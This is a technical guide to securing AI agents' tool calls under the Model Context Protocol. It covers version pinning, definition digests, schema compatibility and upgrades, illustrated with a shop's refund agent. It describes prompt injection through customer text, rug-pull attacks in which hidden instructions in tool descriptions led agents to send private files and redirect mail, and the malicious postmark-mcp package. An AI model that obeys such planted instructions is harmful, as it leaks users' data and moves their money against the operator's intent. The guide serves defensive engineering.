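# Safety contracts for AI tool integrations: version pinning, schema validation and side-effect classification

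## How an agent calls a tool, and what a contract has to fix

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and lets the model act through tools. A tool is a function in an external system, such as a database, a payment service or a code host, that the model can call. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool's name and arguments in the agreed format, ordinary software carries out the call, which may do anything from looking up an address to transferring money. A tool contract records what the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) has approved about a tool: its version, its inputs and outputs, its effects, and how much failure is tolerable.

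The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for such calls. Its hosts are programs that run a model, such as coding assistants and chat applications, and its servers are programs that offer tools and carry out the calls. When it released the revision dated 2026-07-28, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries. This figure doesn't measure the number of users, but a great many integrations now share one message format.

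The example used throughout is a shop with an agent that answers customers' e-mails. The agent has four tools on one server: `get_order` looks up an order, `add_note` writes a note into a customer's record, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `delete_customer` erases a customer's record. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent sets out to refund 25 euros.

### One call, step by step

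The host first asks the server what it offers, with a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a tool definition for each tool. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the part of the specification that governs these messages, the set of tools may change over time and may differ with the caller's credentials, so an agent with read-only credentials might see `get_order` and nothing else. The reply also carries a lifetime in milliseconds, during which the host can treat its copy of the list as fresh. A definition of `issue_refund` could look like this:

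```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "title": "Issue a refund",
  "description": "Pay back part or all of a paid order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000,
        "description": "Amount in cents"
      },
      "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "duplicate"] }
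    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "refund_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["refund_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

The model calls a tool by its `name`. Names should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so a host that connects to both needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix. The `title` is a label for people. The `description` is free text by the server's author, which the model reads when choosing a tool. `inputSchema` defines the permitted arguments, and the optional `outputSchema` does the same for results. `annotations` holds optional statements about the tool's behaviour, in this case that it changes something. A definition may also include icons, but it has no standard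 field for the tool's version.

Both schemas use JSON Schema, a notation for describing which data a program should accept. `type` sets the kind of value, `properties` lists the fields, `required` names the fields that must be present, `enum` gives a closed list of values, and `minimum` and `maximum` bound a number. Setting `additionalProperties` to false rejects any field not listed in `properties`; by default, such fields are accepted. An amount of 2500 is valid here, but the text "25 euros" is not. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained with the release candidate that tool authors may now use the full 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, including alternatives, conditions and references to other schemas. A schema like this one cannot establish whether the order belongs to the customer who is writing or whether the lamp cost 25 euros, because only the shop's database holds those facts.

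The host places the definitions in the model's input, along with the operator's instructions and the customer's e-mail. The model answers with a name and arguments, which the host turns into a `tools/call` request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-10423", "amount": 2500, "reason": "damaged"
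    }
  }
}
```

A real request also has a `_meta` block with the protocol version and the host's capabilities. The host and server used to exchange these once, in a handshake that opened a session. The 2026-07-28 revision dropped both, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, so each request is now independent and any copy of the server can answer it. The version in `_meta` is that of MCP itself, and no standard field states which version of `issue_refund` the host expects.

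The server passes the arguments to the handler, the code that does the work. The handler finds the payment, sends a request to the payment service and returns a result with text in `content` and, if the tool has an output schema, data in `structuredContent`. The server must ensure that this data fits the schema, and the host should check it. If the server needs input from the user first, it can return a result marked `input_required`. The host then asks the user and sends the call again with the answer.

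Errors take two forms. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A failed payment or an out-of-range value produces an ordinary result with the `isError` flag set. The host should show this result to the model, which may correct its arguments and try again. Once the result is in the model's input, the model either calls another tool or writes its reply to the customer.

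### Who controls which part

Several parties have a hand in that one refund, and they do not answer to each other.

| Party | What it controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which servers the agent can reach, with which credentials, under which contract | The shop's own engineers |
| Host maker | What the model sees, when to ask a person, whether to check results | The vendor of the agent software |
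| Server author | The tool definitions and the handlers | The firm behind the customer database |
| Model | Which tool to call, with which arguments | A language model from an outside laboratory |
| Third parties | The text inside e-mails, notes and tool results | The customers |

MCP describes its tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Most of the corresponding duties for hosts are only recommendations, including asking the user before sensitive operations, showing the arguments before sending them, validating results and keeping a log. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. An operator therefore cannot assume that a host follows any of these recommendations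 just because it supports MCP.

Customers have no credentials for the shop's systems, but their words reach the model in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows text embedded in content as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose a customer writes in an order's delivery remarks that support staff must refund the order in full and delete the account. `get_order` returns the remark with the rest of the order, and the model may then call `issue_refund`.

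David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. He blames developers who combine their instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then treat the reply as though a firm boundary had separated the two. Current language models enforce no such boundary. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, defines the term more broadly in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), as any prompt that has unintended effects on the model, including text invisible to people. The Centre also warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, that this class of flaw may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should work on reducing its impact. That advice is useful for tool calls, because a contract will not stop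 the model from obeying a planted instruction, but it can cap a refund and hold back a deletion until a person has reviewed it.

Plenty can go wrong without an attacker. In the shop:

- The tool changes: the server's author switches `amount` from cents to whole euros, and the broken lamp earns its owner 2,500 euros.
- The model sends malformed arguments, leaving out the order number or writing "twenty-five" where the handler expects an integer.
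- Text runs as code: `add_note` saves a note with a script in it, and the script runs in the browser of the employee who opens the record.
- The operator misjudges an effect, taking `delete_customer` for a tool that hides a record when the handler erases it for good.
- The host repeats a call: the connection drops after the refund has gone through, the host tries again, and the customer gets the money twice.

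### What the contract records

Many hosts let an operator approve a tool by its name. Gupta (2026) points out in *ToolContractGate* that such approval fixes very little, because the tool's interface, access requirements and declared effects can all change while the name stays the same. A contract has to fix more than the name, and its parts appear below with made-up entries for the refund tool.

| Part | What it fixes | Entry for `issue_refund` |
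|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Which tool, on which server, in exactly which form | The shop's customer server, with a digest (a short fingerprint) of the approved definition |
| Input and output schemas | Which arguments may go in and which results may come back | The two schemas above |
| Side-effect class | What a call can do to the world | Changes data and moves money, so never read-only |
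| Approval rule | When a person must agree first | Any refund above 100 euros |
| Limits | How much and how often | 500 euros a call, 20 calls an hour |
| Error budget | How many failures are tolerable before agreed restrictions apply | 5 failures in every 1,000 calls |

No standard settles this list, and researchers draw it differently. Gupta's contract has nine sections, including the permissions a caller needs and an audit class, but no output schema and no allowance for failures. *Contract2Tool* (2026) borrows from STRIPS, a classical scheme for automated planning, to describe a tool by the state it requires and the state it produces. `issue_refund` would require a paid order and produce a refunded one. *ToolGate* (2026) checks such conditions at run time. Its procedure skips any tool whose required state does not hold, runs the next candidate, and accepts the result only if it passes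 a second check. This works well for a lookup, but a refund has already been paid by the time the second check runs. If that check fails, the procedure moves on to another candidate tool, which might pay again.

The practice of stating conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs goes back to research on proving programs correct, which Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and others pioneered from the late 1960s. Bertrand Meyer drew on that research for design by contract, a method he built into the programming language Eiffel. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) defines a precondition as what the caller of a routine must guarantee, and a postcondition as what the routine guarantees in return. A violated precondition is always a bug in the caller, so the routine should not test for it.

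This division of labour assumes that somebody can correct the caller's code. When the caller is a language model, no line of code determines what it will send, because its answers vary between runs and a sentence in an e-mail can steer them. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, conclude that a guarantee about a model's output holds only where the surrounding program checks it. Eiffel Software excluded erroneous user input from its contracts, which apply between two software modules, and recommended ordinary checks for it. A model's arguments should be treated like user input. The receiving side has to check them on every call, including in production, where Eiffel's makers thought it usually appropriate to switch off most or all contract checks.

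### Hints and contracts

Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are hints, which an MCP post on the subject distinguishes from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so hosts must not trust annotations unless they trust the server. A host may still use them to decide when to show a warning. For operators who need a guarantee, the post recommends controls outside the annotation, such as a sandbox or network rules.

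Weng and colleagues grade constraints by how firmly a program enforces them. Suppose an agent must never refund more than 50 euros. If that rule appears only in the agent's instructions, it is prompt-only, and it fails whenever the model errs or planted text overrides it. If the host rejects any larger refund, the rule is code-checked, and a larger refund can get through only if the check has a bug. If the agent answers questions about lamps and has no access to `issue_refund`, the rule is capability-bound, because the agent has no means of breaking it.

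The same grading applies to the contract itself. Gupta's software compares a request with the contract and returns a decision such as "block", but the host has to read that decision and act on it. Weng and colleagues found that in Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the denial.

Their wider survey suggests that such gaps are common. They examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. Of the prompt constraints, 67 per cent were only requests to the model, though code could have checked 268 of them. The program ran checks both before and after the call in 82 per cent of the places, but only 5.3 per cent met all the requirements the researchers thought applied.

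That last figure depends on what the researchers considered required. AI agents that had not seen the code derived the requirements from a description of each task, and human reviewers checked them, but another team might have drawn up a somewhat different list. The figure also covers calls that only write or summarise text, although calls that steer the program did hardly better, at 5.8 per cent. The researchers judged that only 114 of the 1,697 gaps lay on a path from a bad reply to real damage. Some of those gaps could cause damage without an attacker. In all five test runs, an agent named JARVIS chose a tool outside its list of candidates because the model had invented an identifier that happened to exist in the full catalogue. The researchers triggered 38 separate flaws and patched each one by enforcing the missing constraint in code. Every patch stopped the original exploit, but only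 23 stopped all its variants.

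## Pinning the version of a tool

The contract's first entry identifies the tool and its version. MCP definitions carry no version, so the operator has to fix one with a pin, a stored exact version or digest that the tool must match before the agent may use it. Pins are meant to catch drift, which is any difference between the tool the operator approved and the current tool. SHA-256, the most common function for computing digests, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing a single byte of the input changes the result.

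### Kinds of pin

A single refund involves several pieces of software that change on separate schedules, so pinning the version of one does not stop the others from changing.

| Pin | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol revision, such as 2026-07-28 | The format of messages between host and server | Every tool and every definition |
| Package version, such as `shop-server@1.4.2` | The release of the server's own code | The libraries that come with it |
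| Hashes in a lockfile | The exact files of the package and its libraries | Configuration, and outside services that the code calls |
| Container digest | A whole image: server, libraries and system files | Configuration, and outside services that the code calls |
| Digest of the tool definition | The text and schemas that the model reads | The handler |
| Model snapshot | The model that reads the definition | Everything on the server |

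Of these pins, the protocol revision guarantees the least about tools. Its date marks the last incompatible change to MCP, according to the glossary of Zuplo, an API software vendor, and compatible changes don't get a new date. The server does check this pin and returns an error if it doesn't support the revision that a request names. Deprecated features also stay in the specification for at least twelve months, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, so operators have time to move.

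Chi's *Pin your MCP server versions* shows how to specify a version for each way of running a server: `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` for `npx`, `==` followed by a version for `uvx`, and `@sha256:` followed by a digest for Docker images. Many getting-started guides leave the version out, so the server can change between sessions even if its users change nothing. For containers, a digest is safer than a tag such as `1.2`, because a publisher can move a tag to a different image.

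A lockfile pins more than a version number does. It lists every library the package pulled in, with a hash of each, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash.

The model belongs on the list because it interprets the tool's definition. A provider may switch a general model name to a new model, which may interpret the same description differently. Where a provider offers dated snapshots, the contract should name the one the operator tested, and the operator should repeat the tests before switching to another.

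### Local and remote servers

How much an operator can pin depends on who runs the server. A local server is a program that the host starts on the operator's machine, usually from a package or a container image. The operator has the code and can pin its exact bytes. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and answers over the network, so its owner can replace a tool's handler between calls.

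The shop's customer server is remote, so the shop can pin only the protocol revision, the definition and the model. Anything more has to come from the supplier, such as advance notice of changes, an address that always serves one release, or a copy of the server for the shop to run itself. Even if the shop runs its own copy, a pinned `issue_refund` handler still sends its request to a payment service that the shop doesn't control.

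Remote servers are easier to monitor than local ones. Most hosts don't record the tool definitions they receive, so trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends putting a gateway between hosts and servers to log every tool list. This works for remote servers, but a local server on a developer's laptop communicates with its host directly, with no network connection for the gateway to monitor. For local servers, the article recommends admitting only those from an approved registry.

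MCP's official registry verifies who published a server by checking ownership of a GitHub account or an internet domain. But Real Python (2026) noted in August that the registry did not require code signing or review the servers' code.

### Rug pulls

Hosts that require approval often require it only once, when the user installs the server. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described a "rug pull", in which a server offers a harmless tool definition, then adds malicious instructions to the description after the user approves it. The company compared this to package indexes, where attackers have long added harmful code to packages that people already trusted.

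Its experiments show what an attacker can gain through a tool's description. The researchers connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to a server with a bogus tool for adding numbers. The tool's description contained instructions that the model read but the user did not see, and the agent sent private files to the server. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog left out most of what the agent was about to send. In a second run, the researchers also connected a trusted server for sending e-mail. The bogus tool's description told the model to redirect all mail, and the agent did so even when the user had named another recipient.

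That second attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, because the model reads all the tool definitions together. Refusing calls to a changed tool therefore doesn't stop it. The host, or a gateway in front of it, has to compare the definitions with the pinned versions before they reach the model, and withhold any that don't match.

Both experiments used descriptions that were malicious from the start. Outside the laboratory, PolicyLayer, a vendor of MCP security software, had found no publicly named victim of a rug pull by April 2026. Pinning a definition also helps to catch changes made without malice. If a supplier switches `amount` from cents to euros and rewords the definition to match, the same check detects the new wording.

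### Pinning a definition, step by step

1. Send `tools/list` with the credentials that the agent will use. The reply may come in pages, so follow `nextCursor` until there are none left.
2. From each tool, take the name, title, description, input schema, output schema and annotations.
3. Write them as canonical JSON, a form in which the same data always gives the same bytes.
4. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the result, one for each tool.
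5. After a person has read the definition and approved it, store the digest with the server's address, the tool's name, the approver and the date. Store the full text as well.
6. On every later fetch, repeat the first four steps and compare, before the definitions reach the model.
7. If a digest differs, withhold the tool and send the new definition to a person.

In Python, the second, third and fourth steps fit in a few lines:

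```python
import hashlib, json

KEEP = ["name", "title", "description",
        "inputSchema", "outputSchema", "annotations"]

def definition_digest(tool):
    kept = {key: tool[key] for key in KEEP if key in tool}
    canonical = json.dumps(kept, sort_keys=True,
                           separators=(",", ":"), ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(canonical.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

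The canonical form matters because the same JSON object can be written in many ways. If a server swaps the order of `name` and `description` or adds a space, a digest of the raw bytes changes. Sorting the keys and removing the optional spaces prevents most of these changes. Python still writes some values differently from other languages, such as `500` and `500.0`, so two programs that must agree on a digest should both follow the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which also specifies how to write numbers. The scheme preserves the order of lists, so a server that moves "late" ahead of "damaged" in the list of refund reasons sets off an alarm even though the meaning is the same.

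A pin detects changes only in the fields it hashes. The method at trackr.live hashes the name, description and input schema, so a server could relabel `delete_customer` as read-only, or drop a field from the output schema, without changing the digest. Hashing both schemas catches the dropped field, and it also catches changes to which arguments are exposed in HTTP headers. In the current Model Context Protocol specification, a server can mark an argument in the input schema so that the host copies its value into a header, where network equipment along the way can read it.

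The specification doesn't require a server's own name to be unique, so the pin should use the server's address, or its package name for a local server. The specification also allows the tool list to vary with credentials, so a tool missing from a list fetched with narrower credentials may still exist. The 2026-07-28 revision made lists easier to compare by no longer allowing them to vary between connections.

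Suppose now that the shop has approved `issue_refund` and the supplier rewrites one sentence:

```diff
- "description": "Pay back part or all of a paid order."
+ "description": "Pay back all of a paid order unless told otherwise."
```

The schemas and annotations are the same as before. The customer with the broken lamp hasn't named an amount, and the lamp was part of an order worth 80 euros. With the old sentence, the model looked up the lamp's price and set the amount to 2500 cents. With the new one, it may well set it to 8000. That value passes every other check in the contract because it is a valid integer, below the 100 euros at which a person must agree and far below the limit of 500 euros per call. But the digest of the definition has changed, so the comparison blocks the tool before the new sentence reaches the model.

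The digest doesn't show what changed or how much it matters, so the reviewer needs to see the stored text next to the new text, with the differences marked. If the shop accepts the change, the new digest replaces the old one. If not, `issue_refund` stays off and employees pay refunds by hand until the supplier and the shop settle the matter.

The digest is also worth keeping in the call log. rul1an's *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026) attaches it to each decision to allow a call, deny it or send it for approval, along with a digest of the policy in force. A reviewer can later tell which wording of the tool definition the decision was based on. The plan explicitly does not claim that a tool with a matching digest is safe. A pinned definition still contains any bad instruction the first approver missed.

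### Tools that appear later

The customer server will eventually offer a fifth tool, say `merge_customers`. The new tool has no stored digest, so a check that only looks for mismatches will pass it. The sample query at trackr.live has this gap because it raises an alarm only when an earlier digest exists. A new tool's description can redirect an agent just as well as a changed description can.

The safe rule is that a tool without a pin doesn't reach the model. ai-tool-guard's *MCP*, the documentation of a library for guarding tool calls, treats an unpinned tool as drift and reports the expected hash as "(not pinned)". MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for software that controls MCP traffic, puts each new digest in a pending state until an administrator approves or rejects it. It rejects automatic pinning of every tool at first sight as a security risk. Automatic pinning would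 detect later changes, but it would also approve whatever the server first offered.

An operator can also limit which tools a server offers to the agent. GitHub's remote MCP server lets users list the tools they want in a request header (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's example lists two, one for reading files and one for reading issues. New tools are then excluded by default. The filter runs on GitHub's side, so it keeps the agent's input small but does not replace a check by the operator.

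A renamed tool counts as new. When a tool disappears, its pin should stay on file so that if `delete_customer` is removed in March and returns in June, the shop can check whether it is the same tool.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service for sending e-mail from software. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company published `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. The package was a local server that let agents send mail through Postmark. According to Koi, the security firm that found the problem, the developer copied the code from Postmark's own repository, and the first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every e-mail to an address the developer controlled.

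Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* prints the code of version 1.0.18 and compares it with the last clean release, 1.0.15. The only notable difference was one line in the handler. The tools' names, descriptions and schemas were apparently the same in both versions, so a digest of the definitions would not have changed, and pinning it would not have caught this rug pull.

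Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 or earlier would have protected users from the malicious release. Its dependencies could still have changed, because the package file lists five libraries and accepts newer compatible releases of each. Only a lockfile would have fixed those versions too. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Anyone who installed the package after that and pinned the version they received had pinned the malicious one.

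Those two dates also show that this tool was clean for two days, whereas Koi presents the case as one of slowly earned trust and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day leaked from about 300 organisations, but it describes this as a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use and assumed a number of e-mails for each. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in all. Since a download is not the same as a working installation, we can't tell from either number how much mail leaked.

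Checking the publisher would have helped more people than pinning a version. Postmark stated that it had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so the company's documentation would have shown that the package was unofficial from its first version. Checking the publisher doesn't help when attackers compromise a genuine package, as apparently happened two months later. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of the MCP server published by Postman, an unrelated maker of API tools, as malicious. Operators who had pinned an earlier version were not exposed to those releases.

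### Signed definitions and published versions

With a pin, each operator has to notice changes alone. Several proposals would make servers declare them.

The most detailed is the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, designed as an extension of MCP. The provider of a tool writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs it with a private key. The host checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the definition if the check fails. It then looks up the last approval:

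- If the version is the same but the content hash differs, the host reports tampering and asks the user again.
- If the version is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version.
- If the version is lower, it logs a warning, and the operator's policy decides what happens next.

In the last case, the published sample code warns the user and then stores the older version as the approved one. Unless developers who build on this code add a rule, a server could return to a release with known flaws without the user being asked.

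A signature proves who wrote a definition, so it would stop a stranger from posing as Postmark, provided the host has Postmark's key from a reliable source. It doesn't stop a provider who turns malicious, because that provider holds the key. The defence then depends on the user reading the new version before agreeing to it. To detect changes in the handler, ETDI allows the definition to include a hash of the interface description of the service behind the tool, but the code can change while that description stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool that starts to search the user's documents but is still labelled version 1.0. If its provider didn't change the interface description, ETDI wouldn't detect the new behaviour.

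ETDI is not part of MCP. Tool definitions in the protocol's 2026-07-28 revision have no signature field, and *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, on PyPI, offers ETDI as a separate build of the protocol's Python library.

Changes to MCP go through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-1575 concerns version numbers for tools, and SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), the design document of an MCP server, named both as active proposals in March, and MCP Hangar recorded SEP-1766 as still open on 1 May 2026. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals, whose latest entry dates from 5 October 2026, lists neither, so neither has been accepted. The index doesn't show whether the maintainers rejected them or the discussion lapsed. Older proposals are harder to follow because Model Context Protocol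 has moved the process from GitHub issues to files in its repository.

Even if SEP-1766 were adopted, a host would have to recompute each digest from the definition it received, because a dishonest server could publish the old digest beside the new text. MCProspero's own scheme similarly depends on the server's honesty, because the supplier sorts changes into those the model absorbs without telling the user, those it mentions at a convenient moment, and those that require the user to reconnect. This is convenient if the user trusts the supplier.

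The current revision helps a host keep its tool list fresh. A host can open a stream and ask for a notice whenever the list changes. The notice contains no details, so the host has to fetch the list again to see what changed, and servers that support these notices are only encouraged to send them. Each list also comes with a lifetime, `ttlMs`, and a `cacheScope` field that determines whether shared caches may keep a copy. A host can use these signals to decide when to run its comparison, but not to conclude that nothing has changed, because a server can alter a definition without sending a notice.

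### What a pin costs

Most alarms will be false. According to trackr.live, they usually come from maintainers rewording descriptions in a routine release or developers still building a server, and teams tend to switch the alarms off within two months. The site gives no counts, and it remains unclear how often suppliers change their definitions. The shop can easily estimate its own rate by running the comparison in a logging mode for a few weeks before letting it block anything. MCP Hangar has settings to log, warn or block for this reason. A warning isn't enough for `issue_refund`. It may be enough for `get_order` in the long run, though a changed description can still mislead the model about other tools.

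To reduce noise from alarms, trackr.live suggests sorting them by whether the server's version changed along with the tool's definition. If both changed, somebody probably installed an update, and the change can wait for re-approval. If only the definition changed, someone should look at once. This is a sensible way to order the review queue as long as the tool stays blocked in either case, because the version is whatever the server's author typed into the code and can be wrong. In Snyk's copy of `postmark-mcp` 1.0.18, the server reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0.

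Scanners are a lighter alternative to a permanent check. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented one that hashes tool descriptions and reports changes since the last run. It runs only when someone starts it, so a change can go unnoticed between runs. It also sent tool names and descriptions to the company for analysis. The suggested command, `uvx mcp-scan@latest`, fetched the newest version of the scanner rather than a pinned one.

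The more serious drawback is that pinning blocks fixes as well as attacks. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran the same calls against older and newer releases of several MCP servers. The November 2025 release of a reference server for Git, the version-control system, treated an argument as a command option and created a file. The December release rejected the call in all three paired runs. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, an MCP server for databases, changed data in read-only mode; version 0.22.6 rejected the call in all five runs. An operator who had pinned either older release would have kept its flaw. The relevant definitions were identical before and after, so a definition digest would not have shown that a fix existed.

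Exact pins can also block calls that would still work as intended. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were waiting while the server's release changed. Exact pinning stopped all six, though only three would have lost their intended effect under the other release.

None of this shows whether pinning lowers risk across many projects. An operator who stays on an old release avoids bad updates but also misses good ones, and the net effect depends on how quickly someone reviews new releases. Waiting before installing new releases reduces the risk from attacks like `postmark-mcp`. The malicious version came out on 17 September and the package was gone from npm by 25 September, so a rule against installing releases less than two weeks old would have avoided it. The same rule would delay urgent fixes by two weeks, so it needs an exception for releases that fix a known flaw.

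The operator can use that exception only after learning of the flaw. OSV, an open database of vulnerable and malicious packages, publishes machine-readable records, so a nightly job can check all pinned versions against them. The record for `postmark-mcp`, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September and marks every version from 1.0.16 on as affected. An alert is urgent even after a package has been removed from the index, because installed copies keep running. Koi pointed out that after `postmark-mcp` was deleted from npm, every installed copy was still forwarding mail.

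## Upgrading a tool without changing what a call means

Even a pinned tool eventually has to be upgraded, if only for a security fix, and many tools change fast. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on the release histories of MCP servers, found that the latest versions had modified 32.5 per cent of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1 per cent. Some changes make old calls fail, which people notice. An old call that still succeeds but does something else is worse for an agent that pays out money.

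### Which schema changes break existing callers

Two rules cover most questions about format compatibility. A new input schema is compatible if it accepts every set of arguments that the old one accepted. A new output schema is compatible if every result it permits would also have been valid under the old one.

| Change | Effect on existing callers | Example for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| New optional input | None, provided that leaving it out gives the old behaviour | An optional `message` to the customer |
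| New required input | Calls without it fail | A mandatory `currency` |
| Removed `enum` value | Calls that use the value fail | "late" disappears from the list of reasons |
| Changed default | Old calls succeed, with a different effect | Refunds with no stated `destination` go to store credit instead of the card |
| Narrowed output | None on the format | `refund_id`, once any text, is now always ten digits |
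| Widened output | Callers may get results they can't handle | `refund_id` can be empty while a payment is pending |

Dropping a required output field counts as widening, because the old schema would have rejected a result without it.

Changing a default breaks neither rule, but Google's *Backwards compatibility*, a design guide for web interfaces, forbids it in any minor release. Under the guide, old code must still compile, old messages must still get through, and old code must still receive what most reasonable developers would expect. MongoDB, a database company, also lists changed defaults as breaking in its API guidelines. In JSON Schema, the `default` keyword only documents a value, and the handler determines what a missing field means, so a supplier can change the behaviour without changing the schema.

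Adding an optional input can cause the same problem. In Google's example, a method that used to return everything gains a page size input, and old callers mistake the first page for the whole list. If `get_order` began to return only the latest ten entries of an order's history, the agent could overlook an earlier refund and issue a second one.

Compatible updates can also give an agent new powers. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports a pilot study of MCP server releases in which a mobile-automation server added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. Old calls stayed valid, but the agent could now name files on the machine. The study's 84 core cases came from only six servers, and two packages accounted for 62 of them, so it is weak evidence of how common such updates are. A reviewer should still treat every new optional argument as a possible extension of what the operator approved.

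Merged tools need similar care. GitHub (2025) combined several tools for reviewing pull requests into one, `pull_request_review_write`, with a `method` argument that selects the operation. Calls to the old names fail immediately, but an operator who allowed one of those operations and blocked another by tool name now needs a rule that checks `method`.

### Descriptions are part of the interface

Any rewording of a tool's description can change how a model behaves, as in the earlier example of the 80-euro refund, whereas an ordinary program ignores the description. A model can also adapt to changes that would break a program. If `issue_refund` gains a required field, the model reads the new schema and will probably fill in the field, though it may make up the value if the customer's e-mail doesn't contain it.

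Small edits to a tool's description can change how often a model picks it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested edited tools against their originals. When the edit added a claim that over 10,000 users worldwide trusted the tool, GPT-4.1 used the edited version in 56.8 per cent of cases and the original in 45.3 per cent. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were nearly equal, at 38.4 and 37.8 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures may not carry over. Because the effect differed between the two models, such tests are worth repeating whenever the model changes.

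*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents perform when the information they work from is wrong, incomplete or cluttered. Each test alters one source, such as the user's request or the tool definitions, but keeps the goal and at least one way of reaching it. Edits to a tool definition leave the software behind it unchanged. Across ten models and all kinds of edits, average scores fell by 21.8 per cent on one set of tasks and 26.4 per cent on another. Edits to tool definitions were not the most damaging kind on either set.

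For one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, they broke down 67 edits to tools:

| Edit to what the model sees | Edited tasks | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a description | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Change a list of allowed values | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |

The smallest edit, which made a tool's description false, did the most harm. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent can still call the tool and the false description causes no error, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood. Even successful runs used about 98,000 more tokens on average after such an edit.

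These numbers are weak evidence, because the 21.1 points are a net loss of only four tasks out of 19, and each of the other rows is a loss of one. The new descriptions were also false, not just reworded. For example, one claimed that a tool for reading text files could open only certain file types. The experiment supports checking that descriptions are true after an upgrade, but it doesn't measure the effect of a harmless rewording.

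An operator can't count on the model to notice, either. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had solved before the edit. The edits covered all sources of information, not only tools. The agent didn't suspect in any of the runs that anything had altered its input.

### A call formed under one release and executed under another

Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 120 euros on a Friday. The contract requires a person to approve any refund above 100 euros, so the call waits. On Saturday the supplier changes the default destination from the customer's card to store credit. On Monday a manager approves the call with its arguments unchanged, and the customer receives store credit.

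Kim and Kang define schema-epoch drift as a call formed in one schema epoch running in another that gives the same arguments a different security effect. A schema epoch is a tool definition together with the code and configuration behind it. The `tools/call` message does not identify the definition the model read. An approval, a retry, a reconnection or a gradual rollout leaves time for the code to change before the call runs.

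Tests with unmodified releases of four MCP servers reproduced the failure. Local recorders captured the requests, so the tests created no real repositories or cloud resources.

| Call | Newer release | Older release | Relevant definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: create a repository, giving only a name | 1.4.0 makes it private | 1.3.0 makes it public | Changed |
| Azure: create a resource without a network setting | 2.0.0-beta.32 turns public access off | beta.31 turns it on | Changed |
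| Git: pass an argument that Git reads as an option | 2025.12.18 rejects it | 2025.11.25 creates a file | Identical |
| DBHub: change data in read-only mode | 0.22.6 rejects it | 0.22.2 changes the database | Identical |

In all four pairs the newer release is safer, so the danger comes from rolling back or from running old and new copies side by side. GitHub (2026) published version 1.4.0 on 17 June. A model that has read that version's definition can correctly leave out `private` when the user wants a private repository. If the call then reaches a server still running 1.3.0, the server treats it as a request for a public one.

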